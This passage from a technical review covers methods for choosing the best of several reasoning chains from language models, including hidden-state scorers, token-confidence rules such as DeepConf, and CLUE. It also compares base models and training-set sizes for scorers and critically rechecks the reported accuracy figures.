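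Finding incorrect steps helped much less in choosing between finished chains. On the same three mathematics sets, a single answer was right 87.4% of the time. Choosing among ten candidates with either this ReProbe or the best PRM raised accuracy to 89.7%, about a fifth of the possible gain, since at least one of the ten was right 98.8% of the time (pass@10). On GSM8K, the only mathematics set for which the paper reports majority voting, voting reached 97.6% and this version of ReProbe 96.1%.

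The results were also mixed when the generator, here Qwen3-1.7B, reasoned in its ordinary thinking mode and each sentence counted as a step. Over five datasets, ReProbe's choices were right 60.6% of the time, the same as those of a rule that uses only the generator's token probabilities. ReProbe was better than the rule on mathematics and worse on general questions.

Step scores can also guide the generator while it is still writing a chain, which a score for the finished chain can't do. In beam search, the generator keeps five partial chains, writes five possible next steps for each, and continues with the five best of the 25. With ReProbe as the scorer, beam search reached 95.6% accuracy on ProofNet, a set of university-level proofs, while no version had exceeded 78.5% with best-of-10. On MATH, however, beam search with the four versions scored between 81.8% and 90.3%, below the 92.4% of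 a single answer. The two tests may have used different samples of problems, but the opposite results make it hard to say whether beam search helps.

### Training the scorer together with the generator

The methods so far keep the generator frozen. *Test-Time Scaling with Reflective Generative Model* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains the generator and scorer together. The resulting model, MetaStone-S1, has versions with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Its scorer is a two-layer network with 5 to 53 million parameters that reads the generator's second-to-last layer at the end of each paragraph of thinking. As reinforcement learning improves the generator, the scorer learns from the chains the generator currently produces, so its training data stays up to date.

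The chain's score is the geometric mean of its step scores, which a low step score reduces more than it reduces TrajSelector's ordinary mean. The chain with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.52 instead of 0.70, so it would rank below the chain with 0.6 throughout.

Wang and colleagues also train on the chain's final label, but they filter out steps for which that label may be wrong. A step in a correct chain counts in the loss only if the scorer already gives it more than 0.5, and a step in an incorrect chain only if the scorer gives it less than 0.5. If the steps of a correct chain score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, training raises the first two scores and leaves out the third step, which may be a mistake. As with the buffer, this loss has a trivial solution. A scorer that gives every step a 1 has zero loss, because it fits the correct chains perfectly and the filter drops all the incorrect ones.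 In practice, the scores of correct and incorrect chains separated after 10 to 50 training steps. The filter improved on plain cross-entropy by about 1 point on AIME 2024, or a third of a problem.

With 32 candidates, the 7-billion-parameter MetaStone-S1 reached 70.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 54.7% for a baseline without the scorer. When a 72-billion-parameter PRM chose instead, accuracy was 68.8%. Matching a scorer nearly 3,000 times larger than its own is impressive, although the 1.4-point lead is less than half a problem. The paper doesn't report majority voting, the alternative that takes the least compute, so the gain over it is unknown. Yu and colleagues object that changing the generator's weights may damage its other abilities, which is why they froze theirs.

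### The thinking or the answer?

TrajSelector and MetaStone-S1 score only the thinking, not the solution that follows. Li and Zhu's results suggest that the thinking is the wrong part to score. They trained HSRM on two generators in thinking mode, once with hidden states from the whole chain and once with only those after the end-of-thinking marker, and tested both versions with best-of-8 on MATH-500.

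| Generator | States read | Accuracy | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Thinking and answer | 82.0 | 0.669 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Answer only | 83.7 | 0.736 |
| Qwen3-4B | Thinking and answer | 86.3 | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-4B | Answer only | 87.0 | 0.884 |

Their explanation is that a state in the middle of the thinking may reflect a mistaken idea that the model corrects later, whereas the states after the thinking come once the model has settled on an answer. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) tracked which parts of the thinking a model attends to as it writes its answer to a quantitative problem, and found that the focus moves from the earlier steps to the later ones. This offers a mechanism by which the answer's hidden states can collect the useful results of a long chain in a few hundred tokens. It also fits Montgomery and colleagues' finding that their text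 scorer did worse when its input included the thinking.

For Qwen3-4B, though, accuracy rose by only 0.7 points, even as AUROC rose from 0.672 to 0.884. The accuracies and their spreads are consistent with three training runs, each tested on 100 problems, which would make the gain two more correct choices out of 300. The AUROC covers only problems with both correct and incorrect candidates, and there may have been few of those because the model was usually right. Li and Zhu don't give pass@8 for this test, so 87% could already be close to the highest accuracy possible when choosing among the candidates.

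HSRM's limit of 100 states is another possible cause. Thinking can contain several hundred paragraphs, so the version that read the whole chain must sometimes have left states out. The paper doesn't say which states this version kept, but if it kept the first 100, it would have missed the answer on long chains.

The two papers' results are compatible. Yu and colleagues showed that a 0.6-billion-parameter reader trained on 133,700 chains can beat a vote using the thinking, but they didn't test a reader on the answer. Li and Zhu showed that a 2-million-parameter reader, trained on far fewer problems, does better with the answer alone. A larger reader may be able to learn which paragraphs the model later abandoned, while a small one that averages over everything probably can't.

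The thinking's one practical advantage is that its states are available sooner. MetaStone-S1 writes a solution only for the chain it has chosen. STEP, a method from *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026), uses step scores to abandon unpromising chains during generation, so it has to act before there is any answer to read. This advantage doesn't matter when choosing among finished chains.

The beginning of a chain looks informative in some tests. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a probe on the state at the end of the first step had an AUROC of 0.787, against 0.754 for the last step and 0.800 for the full chain. But the test had only 89 examples, and the 95% interval for the first step ran from 0.634 to 0.840, so these results don't reliably rank the three. The first step also comes right after the question, so its score may mostly reflect how difficult the question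 is, as Bulut found for a probe on a chain's first four tokens.

### Is the last state enough?

Li and Zhu also ran the most direct test of whether the series of steps matters. They trained HSRM on GSM8K chains from Qwen3-1.7B in non-thinking mode, using either the hidden state at the end of every step or only the one at the end of the last step. They ran this comparison with the generator's last layer and again with its last four layers.

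| States read | Layers | Accuracy, best of 8 | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state only | Last | 86.1 | 0.691 |
| One per step | Last | 86.3 | 0.714 |
| Final state only | Last four | 86.3 | 0.715 |
| One per step | Last four | 86.9 | 0.724 |

With one layer, reading every step raised the AUROC by 0.023 and the accuracy by 0.2 points. Reading three more layers at the final token alone raised both by as much. The gain in AUROC is uncertain, because what appears to be the same scorer, with the same generator and benchmark, got an AUROC of only 0.670 in another of the paper's experiments, and that difference is about twice as large as the gain from reading every step.

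They also tested whether relating the steps to one another helps, by replacing the Transformer with a simpler network that processes each state separately and averages the results. This network can't detect that step 7 contradicts step 3 unless the generator's own state at step 7 already reflects the contradiction. Over eight combinations of generator and dataset, both networks averaged an AUROC of 0.614, and their average accuracies differed by 0.1 points.

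This makes sense if the last hidden state already summarizes the steps, because rereading them would then add little information. SCATR similarly found that reading more tokens didn't help.

GSM8K chains are short, however, and a single state may be a poorer summary of several hundred paragraphs of thinking. TrajSelector's lead over voting is the main reason to think a sequence of states could help with chains that long. But Yu and colleagues didn't test their 0.6-billion-parameter model on the last state alone, so the lead could equally come from the model's size, pretraining or large training set.

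## Can internal signals work without a trained scorer?

The scorers described so far learn their weights from labelled chains. Several other methods instead apply a fixed formula to numbers the generator has already computed. When used to pick a single chain, these formulas have generally done no better than majority voting. They work better for deciding which chains get a vote, though the gain varies a lot between generators.

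### Confidence from token probabilities

When a generator puts nearly all of the probability on one next token, it is confident about how to continue. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, turn this into a score for the whole chain. For n tokens and a vocabulary of V possible tokens, self-certainty is

$$-\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\left(V\,p_{ij}\right)$$

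where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of token j at position i. The score is zero if every token is always equally likely, and it rises as the probabilities become more uneven.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use nearly the same measure in a method called DeepConf. Their token confidence averages over only the k most likely tokens:

$$C_i=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_{ij}$$

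With a vocabulary of four tokens and k = 4, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a token confidence of 3.46, while 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 1.51. Subtracting log 4, which is 1.39, turns these into self-certainties of 2.08 and 0.12. Most of the 3.46 comes from the three unlikely tokens, because the logarithms of their probabilities are large and negative. Neither measure depends on which token the model sampled.

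An average over a whole chain can hide a short stretch of confusion. Fu and colleagues therefore also average over a sliding window G, typically of 2,048 tokens, which gives the group confidence:

$$C_G=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}C_i$$

The lowest group confidence is the smallest value of $C_G$ anywhere in the chain, and a gentler version averages the lowest 10% of the windows. Tail confidence is the average over the last 2,048 tokens. Here are two invented chains of six tokens, with a window and a tail of two tokens each:

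| Chain | Token confidences | Whole-chain average | Lowest group | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 1, 1, 4 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| B | 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 3 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

The whole-chain average ranks A first, and the other two measures rank B first.

### Picking one chain, weighting votes or filtering them

Kang and colleagues tested self-certainty with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three sets of mathematics problems and one set of questions about code. On average, the first usable answer was right 47.9% of the time, the answer from the chain with the highest self-certainty 52.7%, and the majority vote 56.2%. On MATH, self-certainty trailed voting by 4.0 points with 8 candidates and 6.7 with 64. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that token certainty ranks chains for the same question only weakly.

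Self-certainty can also be used to weight the vote. Chains are ranked by self-certainty, and the chain ranked r-th of N gets $(N-r+1)^p$ votes. With p = 0 this is ordinary majority voting, and with a very large p the top chain's answer always wins. The best p tested averaged 56.5%, only 0.3 points above plain voting. Choosing the answer whose chains had the highest *average* self-certainty did far worse, scoring 32.9% on MATH against 63.4% for voting. Under that rule, an answer given by only one chain can win if that chain's score happens to be unusually high.

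DeepConf also weights votes by confidence. Fu and colleagues drew 512 chains for each problem from four mathematics contests. Weighting by whole-chain confidence alone never changed accuracy by more than 0.4 points, probably because the chains' confidences are similar. Discarding most of the chains had more effect. The table shows the change in accuracy, compared with a plain vote of all 512 chains, when only the 10% with the highest tail confidence voted.

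| Generator | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BRUMO 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | +6.6 | +5.1 | +0.1 | +14.3 | +6.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.1 | +0.1 | −2.1 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.7 | +2.9 | +2.7 | −4.0 | +0.6 |

Nearly all of the benefit was for one generator. Each contest has 30 problems, so even the 14-point gain is only about four problems. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to wrong chains with high confidence, and suggest keeping 90% of the chains as a safer option. Doing so usually scored within about a point of the plain vote.

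### Is it confidence or length?

A low score for the worst window may say little about confidence, as Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, found with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The test used 16 chains for each of 200 problems from MATH-500 and 300 from GSM8K, and compared lowest group confidence with a rule that simply ranks shorter chains higher. These are the within-problem AUROCs:

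| Score | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest group confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Shortest chain first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest group confidence, with the effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Once Mallappa removed the part of the score that length predicts, the remainder was no better than chance. Length predicts the score largely because a long chain contains more windows than a short one, so its worst window tends to be worse, just as the coldest day of a decade is usually colder than the coldest day of a year.

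Averaging over 2,048 tokens does not remove this effect, because confidence drifts slowly and whole windows differ. If confidence varied independently from token to token, averaging would nearly cancel the effect. Mallappa tested this within single chains on MATH-500. The lowest group confidence fell by 0.74 as the portion examined grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, but by only 0.15 when Mallappa shuffled the same tokens.

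An average over the whole chain should be less affected by length, and Kang and colleagues found that self-certainty hardly varied with it. In Mallappa's data, this held for correct chains on MATH-500 but not on GSM8K, and the whole-chain average also dropped to about chance after controlling for length. Filtering chains didn't consistently beat voting over all of them either.

This result comes from one small model, and only 31 of the MATH-500 problems had both right and wrong answers to compare. It doesn't show that DeepConf's gains with DeepSeek-8B came from length, but it means that anyone testing a confidence filter should also try keeping the shortest 10% of the chains.

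### CLUE: distance from past successes

Hidden states can also be scored without fitting a network. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, do it with averages and distances:

1. For each chain, they take the hidden states from every layer at the marker that ends the thinking, and subtract those at the marker that opens it. The result, Δ, has one vector per layer.
2. They average Δ over 10,000 correct past chains to get a success centroid, and over 10,000 incorrect ones to get a failure centroid.
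3. For a new chain, they measure the distance from its Δ to each centroid. With L layers, the distance to the success centroid S is

$$d(\Delta,S)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lVert\Delta_l-S_l\rVert$$

All candidates for a problem have the same hidden states at the opening marker, since only the prompt comes before it. Subtracting them therefore adds no information about an individual candidate. The subtraction is meant to remove some of the problem's influence, so that one pair of centroids can be used for many problems.

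CLUE needs no training, but it does use 20,000 labelled chains, four times as many as LiLaVe. The training it avoids is also quick. Shyamal and colleagues fitted each of SCATR's small networks in under seven minutes.

CLUE classifies a chain as right or wrong by checking which centroid is nearer. With a single layer, this would be a linear probe whose boundary lies halfway between the centroids. But CLUE ranks candidates only by their distance to the success centroid, which can discard useful information. Suppose the success centroid is at 0 on a line and the failure centroid is at 4. A chain at −3 is further into the success side of the boundary than a chain at 1, but CLUE ranks it lower because it is further from 0.

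Liang and colleagues tested CLUE on 64 candidate chains per problem. They built the centroids from older AIME problems and MATH, so the science questions in GPQA covered subjects that the centroids did not. The last column shows results for a majority vote among the 16 chains that CLUE ranked highest.

| Generator | Test | One answer | Majority of 64 | DeepConf | CLUE, top chain | CLUE, vote of top 16 |
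|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 45.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| Nemotron-1.5B | AIME 2025 | 35.0 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| Nemotron-1.5B | GPQA | 41.9 | 44.4 | 40.2 | 46.5 | 44.4 |
| Polaris-4B | AIME 2024 | 79.2 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| Polaris-4B | AIME 2025 | 75.4 | 80.0 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| Polaris-4B | GPQA | 55.2 | 56.6 | 55.7 | 52.5 | 59.6 |
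| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2024 | 87.1 | 90.0 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 75.8 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek-8B | GPQA | 54.9 | 61.1 | 62.1 | 56.6 | 62.6 |

Across the three generators, CLUE's top chain was right on 4 more AIME problems than the majority vote, out of 180 attempts, but on 13 fewer GPQA questions, out of 594. A vote among CLUE's top 16 chains never scored below the full vote, and it gained 9 AIME problems and 9 GPQA questions. Six of the 9 AIME problems came from the weakest generator, so there is little evidence of a gain with the stronger ones.

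The DeepConf column is a check on Fu and colleagues' results. DeepConf again helped DeepSeek-8B, but it did not beat the vote in any of the six tests with the two smaller generators.

Liang and colleagues report that CLUE did little for two other models trained to imitate correct chains. They suggest that such training leaves right and wrong reasoning poorly separated in the hidden states. This explanation is incomplete, because DeepSeek-8B also learned from another model's chains, yet the vote of the top 16 improved its results slightly in all three tests.

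### How far the hidden state travels

CLUE compares a chain with past chains. Two other methods use only how the hidden state moves while the generator reasons. Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, define three signals:

- Net change is the difference between the hidden states at the start and end of the reasoning.
- Accumulated change adds up the changes between intermediate points.
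- Aligned change measures how far those changes lead towards the final state.

For example, suppose a hidden state had only two numbers and moved from (0, 0) to (3, 0) and then to (3, 4). In straight-line distance, the net change is 5 and the accumulated change is 3 + 4 = 7. One simple measure of alignment is the cosine of the angle between each move and the direct route from start to finish. The cosines are 0.6 for the first move and 0.8 for the second, where 1 would mean moving in the same direction as the direct route and −1 in the opposite direction.

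These signals predicted accuracy better than the generator's output confidence did. Overall, Vilas and colleagues report 2.6% higher accuracy than majority voting with up to 70% fewer tokens. The table gives the results for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with the average number of chains per problem in brackets. TSP is a set of travelling-salesman problems, where the task is to find a short route through several cities.

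| Rule | GPQA | AIME 2025 | TSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 59.9 (5) | 56.7 (5) | 27.5 (5) |
| Shortest chain | 60.9 (5) | 50.0 (5) | 28.8 (5) |
| Net change | 61.1 (1.7) | 61.9 (1.2) | 28.6 (1.4) |
| Accumulated change | 62.1 (1.9) | 58.7 (2.6) | 30.9 (1.6) |
| Aligned change | 61.1 (1.6) | 60.3 (1.4) | 29.5 (2.1) |

Matching a vote of five with fewer than two chains substantially reduces sampling, and on AIME, using the signals clearly differed from picking the shortest chain. The evidence for gains in accuracy is weaker. The average of 1.2 chains implies that the method accepts a chain as soon as its signal passes a cut-off, and setting that cut-off well probably requires labelled chains.

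The AIME figures also don't correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 30. They would fit three tests on 21 problems each, perhaps because *Tracing the Traces* used the other nine to set the cut-off. If so, it compares its signals on 21 problems with a vote on all 30. In any case, 5 points on AIME is one or two problems, and five votes are a weaker baseline than the 64 or 512 in the other studies.

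Latent Velocity Entropy, from *Beyond Logits*, a paper at the ICML 2026 conference, is based on the idea that successful reasoning has a more concentrated pattern of changes. A natural way to measure concentration is to divide each change by the total, which gives shares $q_t$, and compute their entropy:

$$-\sum_t q_t\log q_t$$

Four changes of 7, 1, 1 and 1 have an entropy of 0.94, while four equal changes have the maximum, 1.39. The maximum is the logarithm of the number of changes, so raw entropy tends to rise with length and could have the same problem that Mallappa found. The paper includes a normalised variant, which nearly matched majority voting on MATH-500 with far fewer samples. Like the latent-trajectory signals, it looks more promising for saving samples than for choosing better answers.

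### What training adds

Li and Zhu provide the broadest comparison of trained and untrained scoring on the same candidates. Across four mathematics benchmarks and four generator sizes, HSRM beat the best of their seven untrained rules in 12 of 16 settings, tied in 2 and lost in 2. Its largest win was 2.4 points.

The best rule varied across the 16 settings, so a user who had to choose one in advance would probably fall further behind HSRM. The total log-probability of the chain's tokens won seven times, the shortest chain three times, and the fewest steps once. Two rules based on entropy won the other five. Total log-probability falls with every added token, so the winning rule in 11 of the 16 settings was one that tends to favor short chains. Length is therefore again the first baseline to try.

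For mathematics, then, there is a modest case for using a small trained scorer over a rule that needs no training. If no labelled problems are available, weighting votes by self-certainty still helps a little. Filtering with DeepConf is riskier. In the contest results above, it scored as much as 14 points above a plain vote and as much as 7 below it.

Untrained rules are harder to use on code, because there is usually no vote for them to improve. Shyamal and colleagues tried five measures of token certainty, including entropy and the gap between the two most likely tokens. They also tried averaging confidence over the whole chain, its tail, or its least confident windows. On code, every version did about as well as a random pick, and none was consistently better than the others. SCATR beat the best confidence rule with all four generators.

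Kang and colleagues had reported better results on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, where self-certainty beat greedy decoding (always taking the most likely token) with two generators. But greedy decoding is easy to beat. In their other tests, it was on average 1.9 points less accurate than just taking the first usable sampled answer. Self-certainty did improve on LiveCodeBench as the number of candidates grew, so its choices there weren't entirely random.

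## Which base model and training data suit a scorer?

A scorer that reads text usually starts from an existing language model, called its base model, because it must be able to process language and mathematics before it can score a chain. A scorer that reads hidden states can start from random weights. The choice of base model matters for text scorers, but the best one is hard to predict. The training chains probably matter at least as much for both kinds of scorer.

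### Forty base models, one training set

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi et al., 2025) compared 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters as starting points for reward models. The researchers trained every model on HelpSteer2, a set of human judgments of chatbot responses, with the same batch size and number of passes, and tuned only the learning rate for each model. They ran the comparison with the Bradley-Terry loss and again with a loss that trains the model to predict ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity.

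The test was RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. A reward model's score is how often it ranks the preferred response higher, averaged over four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Both responses answer the same prompt, so recognising easy prompts doesn't raise the score, just as it doesn't raise a within-problem AUROC.

At the end of 2024, about half of the top 30 reward models on RewardBench started from Llama 3 models. Within each of three size bands, the best base beat the Llama 3 model by a relative 3% to 14%, where 14% on a score of 75 would be about 10 points. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models consistently did better than Llama. This spread is a good reason to try several bases, though the ranking is of little use now because the models all date from 2024 or earlier.

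Training all 40 models took about 4,500 GPU-hours, so Ahrabian and colleagues also looked for a way to predict the best base from published results. Several of 33 common benchmarks correlated with reward-model accuracy at 0.8 or more. The strongest correlation was with ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another. But size probably produces much of this correlation, since a 10-billion-parameter model tends to beat a 0.5-billion one at nearly everything. A high correlation over all 40 models is therefore weak evidence about which of two models of the same size will make the better reward model, just as a high pooled AUROC is weak evidence that a scorer can rank two answers to the same problem. The top few models on a benchmark often didn't make the best reward models.

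A formula that combined four benchmarks with the parameter count produced a list of the top 5 to 10 models that overlapped with the true list by 18% more, on average, than the best single benchmark's list. However, the researchers fitted the final formula to all 40 models and apparently measured the overlap on the same 40, so it would probably do less well on new ones.

### Should the base be a chat model?

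Developers turn a pretrained model into a chat model in several stages, together called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning comes first and teaches the model to imitate example answers. Later stages often train it to give answers people prefer, or reward it for correct answers to problems that can be checked. Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from six versions of Llama-3.1-8B, including three successive checkpoints of Tülu 3, an openly documented chat model.

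| Starting point | Reasoning | Average of four categories |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| Tülu 3, after supervised fine-tuning | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| Tülu 3, after preference training as well | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| Tülu 3, final version | 78.5 | 80.2 |
| Meta's own chat version | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| Hermes 3 | 74.0 | 81.1 |

On average, every chat version made a much better reward model than the pretrained one. The whole gain came from supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages of Tülu 3 reversed some of it. But most of the gain was in hard chat (up 17 points) and safety (up 20 points), which test what people prefer rather than whether a solution is right.

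The reasoning column is more relevant to a scorer of reasoning. In that column, two chat versions scored well above the pretrained model, two scored about the same, and Hermes 3 scored 5 points lower. Tülu 3's score fell after its final training stage, even though that stage trains partly on mathematics. The researchers note that only 31% of the reasoning prompts concern mathematics and the rest concern code. These scores come from reward models trained on human preferences, so they are indirect evidence about scorers trained on right and wrong answers.

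Yu and colleagues made a more direct comparison. Their TrajSelector scorer starts from Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the pretrained version of a small model, and it chose better than a scorer that started from the post-trained version, Qwen3-0.6B. They attribute this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. They think a model without RLHF adapts to a broader range of tasks.

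There are several reasons to doubt this explanation. The tests were all competition mathematics, like the training data, so they didn't measure breadth. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) also describes the smaller chat models as distilled, meaning trained to imitate a larger model, so any effect of RLHF on Qwen3-0.6B would have been indirect. Finally, the scorer uses the model in an unusual way, giving it hidden states instead of words and updating all of its weights in training.

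The learning rate is another possible cause. Ahrabian and colleagues searched for a separate rate for each base, while Yu and colleagues list a single rate, which may have suited the pretrained version better. The Tülu 3 results give some support to the idea that preference training harms a scorer, but they aren't a reason to skip post-training altogether. The sensible course is to try the pretrained model, the chat model and, if released, the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning.

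### Does a reader of hidden states need to know language?

TrajSelector's scorer was pretrained on ordinary text before it received any hidden states. It isn't obvious why this should help, since a new linear layer has to convert the generator's hidden states into input for the scorer. A general ability to relate distant parts of a long sequence might carry over.

The smaller hidden-state scorers, including HSRM, SWIFT and SCATR, all start from random weights. HSRM has about 2 million parameters, and Li and Zhu's simpler version without a Transformer did about as well with 0.4 million. These scorers still benefit from the generator's language pretraining. The generator has already processed the problem and the chain, so the scorer only has to learn which directions in the resulting hidden states go with correct answers.

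Pretraining may matter more for a scorer as large as TrajSelector's. A network with 0.6 billion parameters, trained from random weights on 133,700 chains, could easily memorise them. Training the same network from random weights and from Qwen3-0.6B-Base would test whether pretraining helps. Yu and colleagues compared only the two pretrained starting points, so TrajSelector's lead over voting isn't evidence that a scorer of hidden states needs language pretraining.

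### Encoders, reasoning models and shared families

Most generators are decoders, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In an encoder, each token can also attend to later ones. An encoder should in principle be better at scoring the steps of a finished chain, because it can lower the score of step 7 if the generator abandoned that idea at step 12. A decoder is the natural choice for a chain that is still being generated.

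Not all encoders have the 512-token limit that ruled out BERT for TrajSelector; EORM accepts 4,096 tokens. ModernBERT also worked well as a student of Weaver. But none of the studies covered here trains an encoder and a decoder of the same size on the same chains, so neither has a measured advantage.

There is equally little evidence on whether the base should be a reasoning model. Montgomery and colleagues started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek trained to imitate the chains of thought of its large reasoning model R1. A base that can solve some of the problems might well be better at spotting errors, but their main results use only this base, so they don't show how much starting from a reasoning model helped.

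A scorer can fail even when its base model is closely related to the generator. In the test, the two models came from the same series, but the scorer did worse than majority voting on all three mathematics sets.

A shared family could even make the scorer worse, because a small model trained on much the same data as the generator may give high scores to the generator's mistakes, such as assuming that the two price changes in the coat problem cancel. For hidden-state scorers, a shared family probably matters little. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-0.6B lay out their hidden states differently, so TrajSelector has to learn to translate between them just as it would for an unrelated pair.

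### The input or the training data?

Hidden-state scorers usually have two advantages over the ready-made reward models they beat. They read the generator's hidden states, and they are trained on labelled chains from that same generator. Measuring how much each advantage contributes requires training a text scorer on the same chains.

For each generator and dataset, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Eurus-7B, one of the ready-made reward models they had compared with SWIFT, on the same 6,000 problems with eight chains each. The table gives best-of-N accuracy, averaged over three generators and over 4, 16 and 64 candidates. The last column, calculated from these averages, is the share of SWIFT's lead over the ready-made Eurus that fine-tuning removed.

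| Dataset | Eurus, ready-made | Eurus, fine-tuned | SWIFT | Share of lead closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 51.0 | 51.1 | 57.5 | 2% |
| GSM8K | 84.8 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 86% |
| AQuA-RAT (multiple-choice algebra) | 46.5 | 67.9 | 72.8 | 81% |
| Code comprehension | 50.8 | 63.7 | 71.7 | 62% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 73.8 | 77.8 | 80.8 | 57% |
| CoinFlip (tracking a coin through flips) | 72.0 | 93.2 | 93.3 | 99% or more |

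On five of the six sets, training on the right chains closed more than half of the gap. Some of this improvement was easy to get because the ready-made Eurus started out weak. On AQuA-RAT, for example, it was less accurate than a single answer (46.5% against 50.7%).

On MATH, fine-tuning made almost no difference, and SWIFT stayed 6.4 points ahead. The hidden states may contain something that a 7-billion-parameter model can't recover from the text, or the fine-tuning may have been too light. It used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to them. At the rank of 4 used here, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix gets about 33,000 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. Each training pair also matched one random correct chain with one random incorrect chain for the same problem, so many of the eight chains may have gone unused.

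EORM gained 14 points on MATH using the generator's own chains, so a gain of 0.1 points seems more likely to come from too little training than from a limit of scoring from text.

Shyamal and colleagues compared SCATR with a much larger scorer trained on the same chains. They fine-tuned the generator, again with LoRA, to predict "yes" or "no" for whether a chain is correct, and ranked candidates by the probability of "yes". The fine-tuned generator beat SCATR in six of ten combinations of generator and test set and lost in four, and it led by an average of 1.2 points across all ten. Its largest lead was on AIME with GPT-OSS-20B, where it scored 94.8% and SCATR 89.8% according to the paper's tables, although the paper's text reports a tie at 95%.

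So a scorer with a few million parameters nearly matched models with 1.7 to 20 billion. This doesn't show that hidden states are a better input than text, because the fine-tuned generator computes almost the same hidden states when it rereads a chain, apart from LoRA's small corrections. The experiment mainly shows that retraining the layers that produce those states adds little. The fine-tuned generator also received only the last 16,384 tokens of each chain, or 4,096 for GPT-OSS-20B, which may have hurt its performance on long chains.

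Li and Zhu changed the input more completely by training a text encoder on GSM8K chains from Qwen3-1.7B. The encoder had 2.6 million parameters, about the same as HSRM. It chose correctly for 82.2% of problems, with a within-problem AUROC of 0.519, while HSRM reached 86.3% and 0.714.

This is a weak control because the text encoder started from random weights, as EORM apparently does, and trained on at most 32,000 chains about 500 grade-school problems. Jiang and colleagues trained the original EORM on nearly 500 times as many chains. HSRM's input, by contrast, came from a generator that could already process English and do arithmetic. The word-based scorer in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* showed that a simple scorer can find a signal in text.

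Li and Zhu also combined the text encoder with hidden states from the last four layers. Accuracy was 86.2%, slightly below the 86.9% from the hidden states alone. They conclude that raw text adds complexity without improving selection, but their text encoder had learned almost nothing, so it was unlikely to help.

The three controls suggest that training on familiar chains accounts for much of the lead over ready-made reward models. They also show that a tiny scorer can use those chains about as well as a fine-tuned model hundreds or thousands of times larger. They don't show that hidden states help detect errors that can't be detected from the text. A fairer test would fine-tune all the weights of a pretrained text model with a few hundred million parameters on the same chains as a hidden-state scorer, then have both choose from the same candidates. The main benefit of hidden states may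 be that a scorer can learn to use them from few examples.

### How many problems?

Hidden-state scorers need few examples. SWIFT used 48,000 chains per dataset, while the six ready-made reward models in Guo and colleagues' comparison trained on 160,000 to 1.5 million responses. SWIFT's accuracy was still rising at 48,000 chains, so more data might have improved it.

Shyamal and colleagues measured how smaller training sets affect SCATR. They trained it on parts of one coding set and tested it on the other, with 16 chains per problem. The table averages the results over four generators.

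| Share used for training | HumanEval problems | Accuracy on KodCode | KodCode problems | Accuracy on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 64.5 | 100 | 68.7 |
| 25% | 41 | 67.2 | 250 | 69.3 |
| 50% | 82 | 68.1 | 500 | 69.5 |
| 100% | 164 | 68.8 | 1,000 | 69.5 |

When trained on 16 problems, SCATR did no better than the best untrained confidence rule, which averaged 64.8% on KodCode. With 41 problems it was clearly ahead, and going beyond a few hundred added almost nothing. Results also varied more with small training sets. For GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation was 6.6 points with 16 problems and 0.7 with all 164.

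Li and Zhu found a similar pattern for HSRM on mathematics, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator and 64 chains per training problem.

| Dataset | Training problems | Accuracy, best of 8 | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 25 | 83.4 | 0.612 |
| GSM8K | 500 | 86.2 | 0.716 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 75.5 | 0.528 |
| MATH-500 | 125 | 77.8 | 0.596 |

With only 10 problems, the scorer ranked candidates barely better than chance.

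A few hundred labelled problems are a reasonable target for training a small hidden-state scorer. A larger scorer probably needs more, and a text scorer trained from random weights needs far more.

### Which chains to keep

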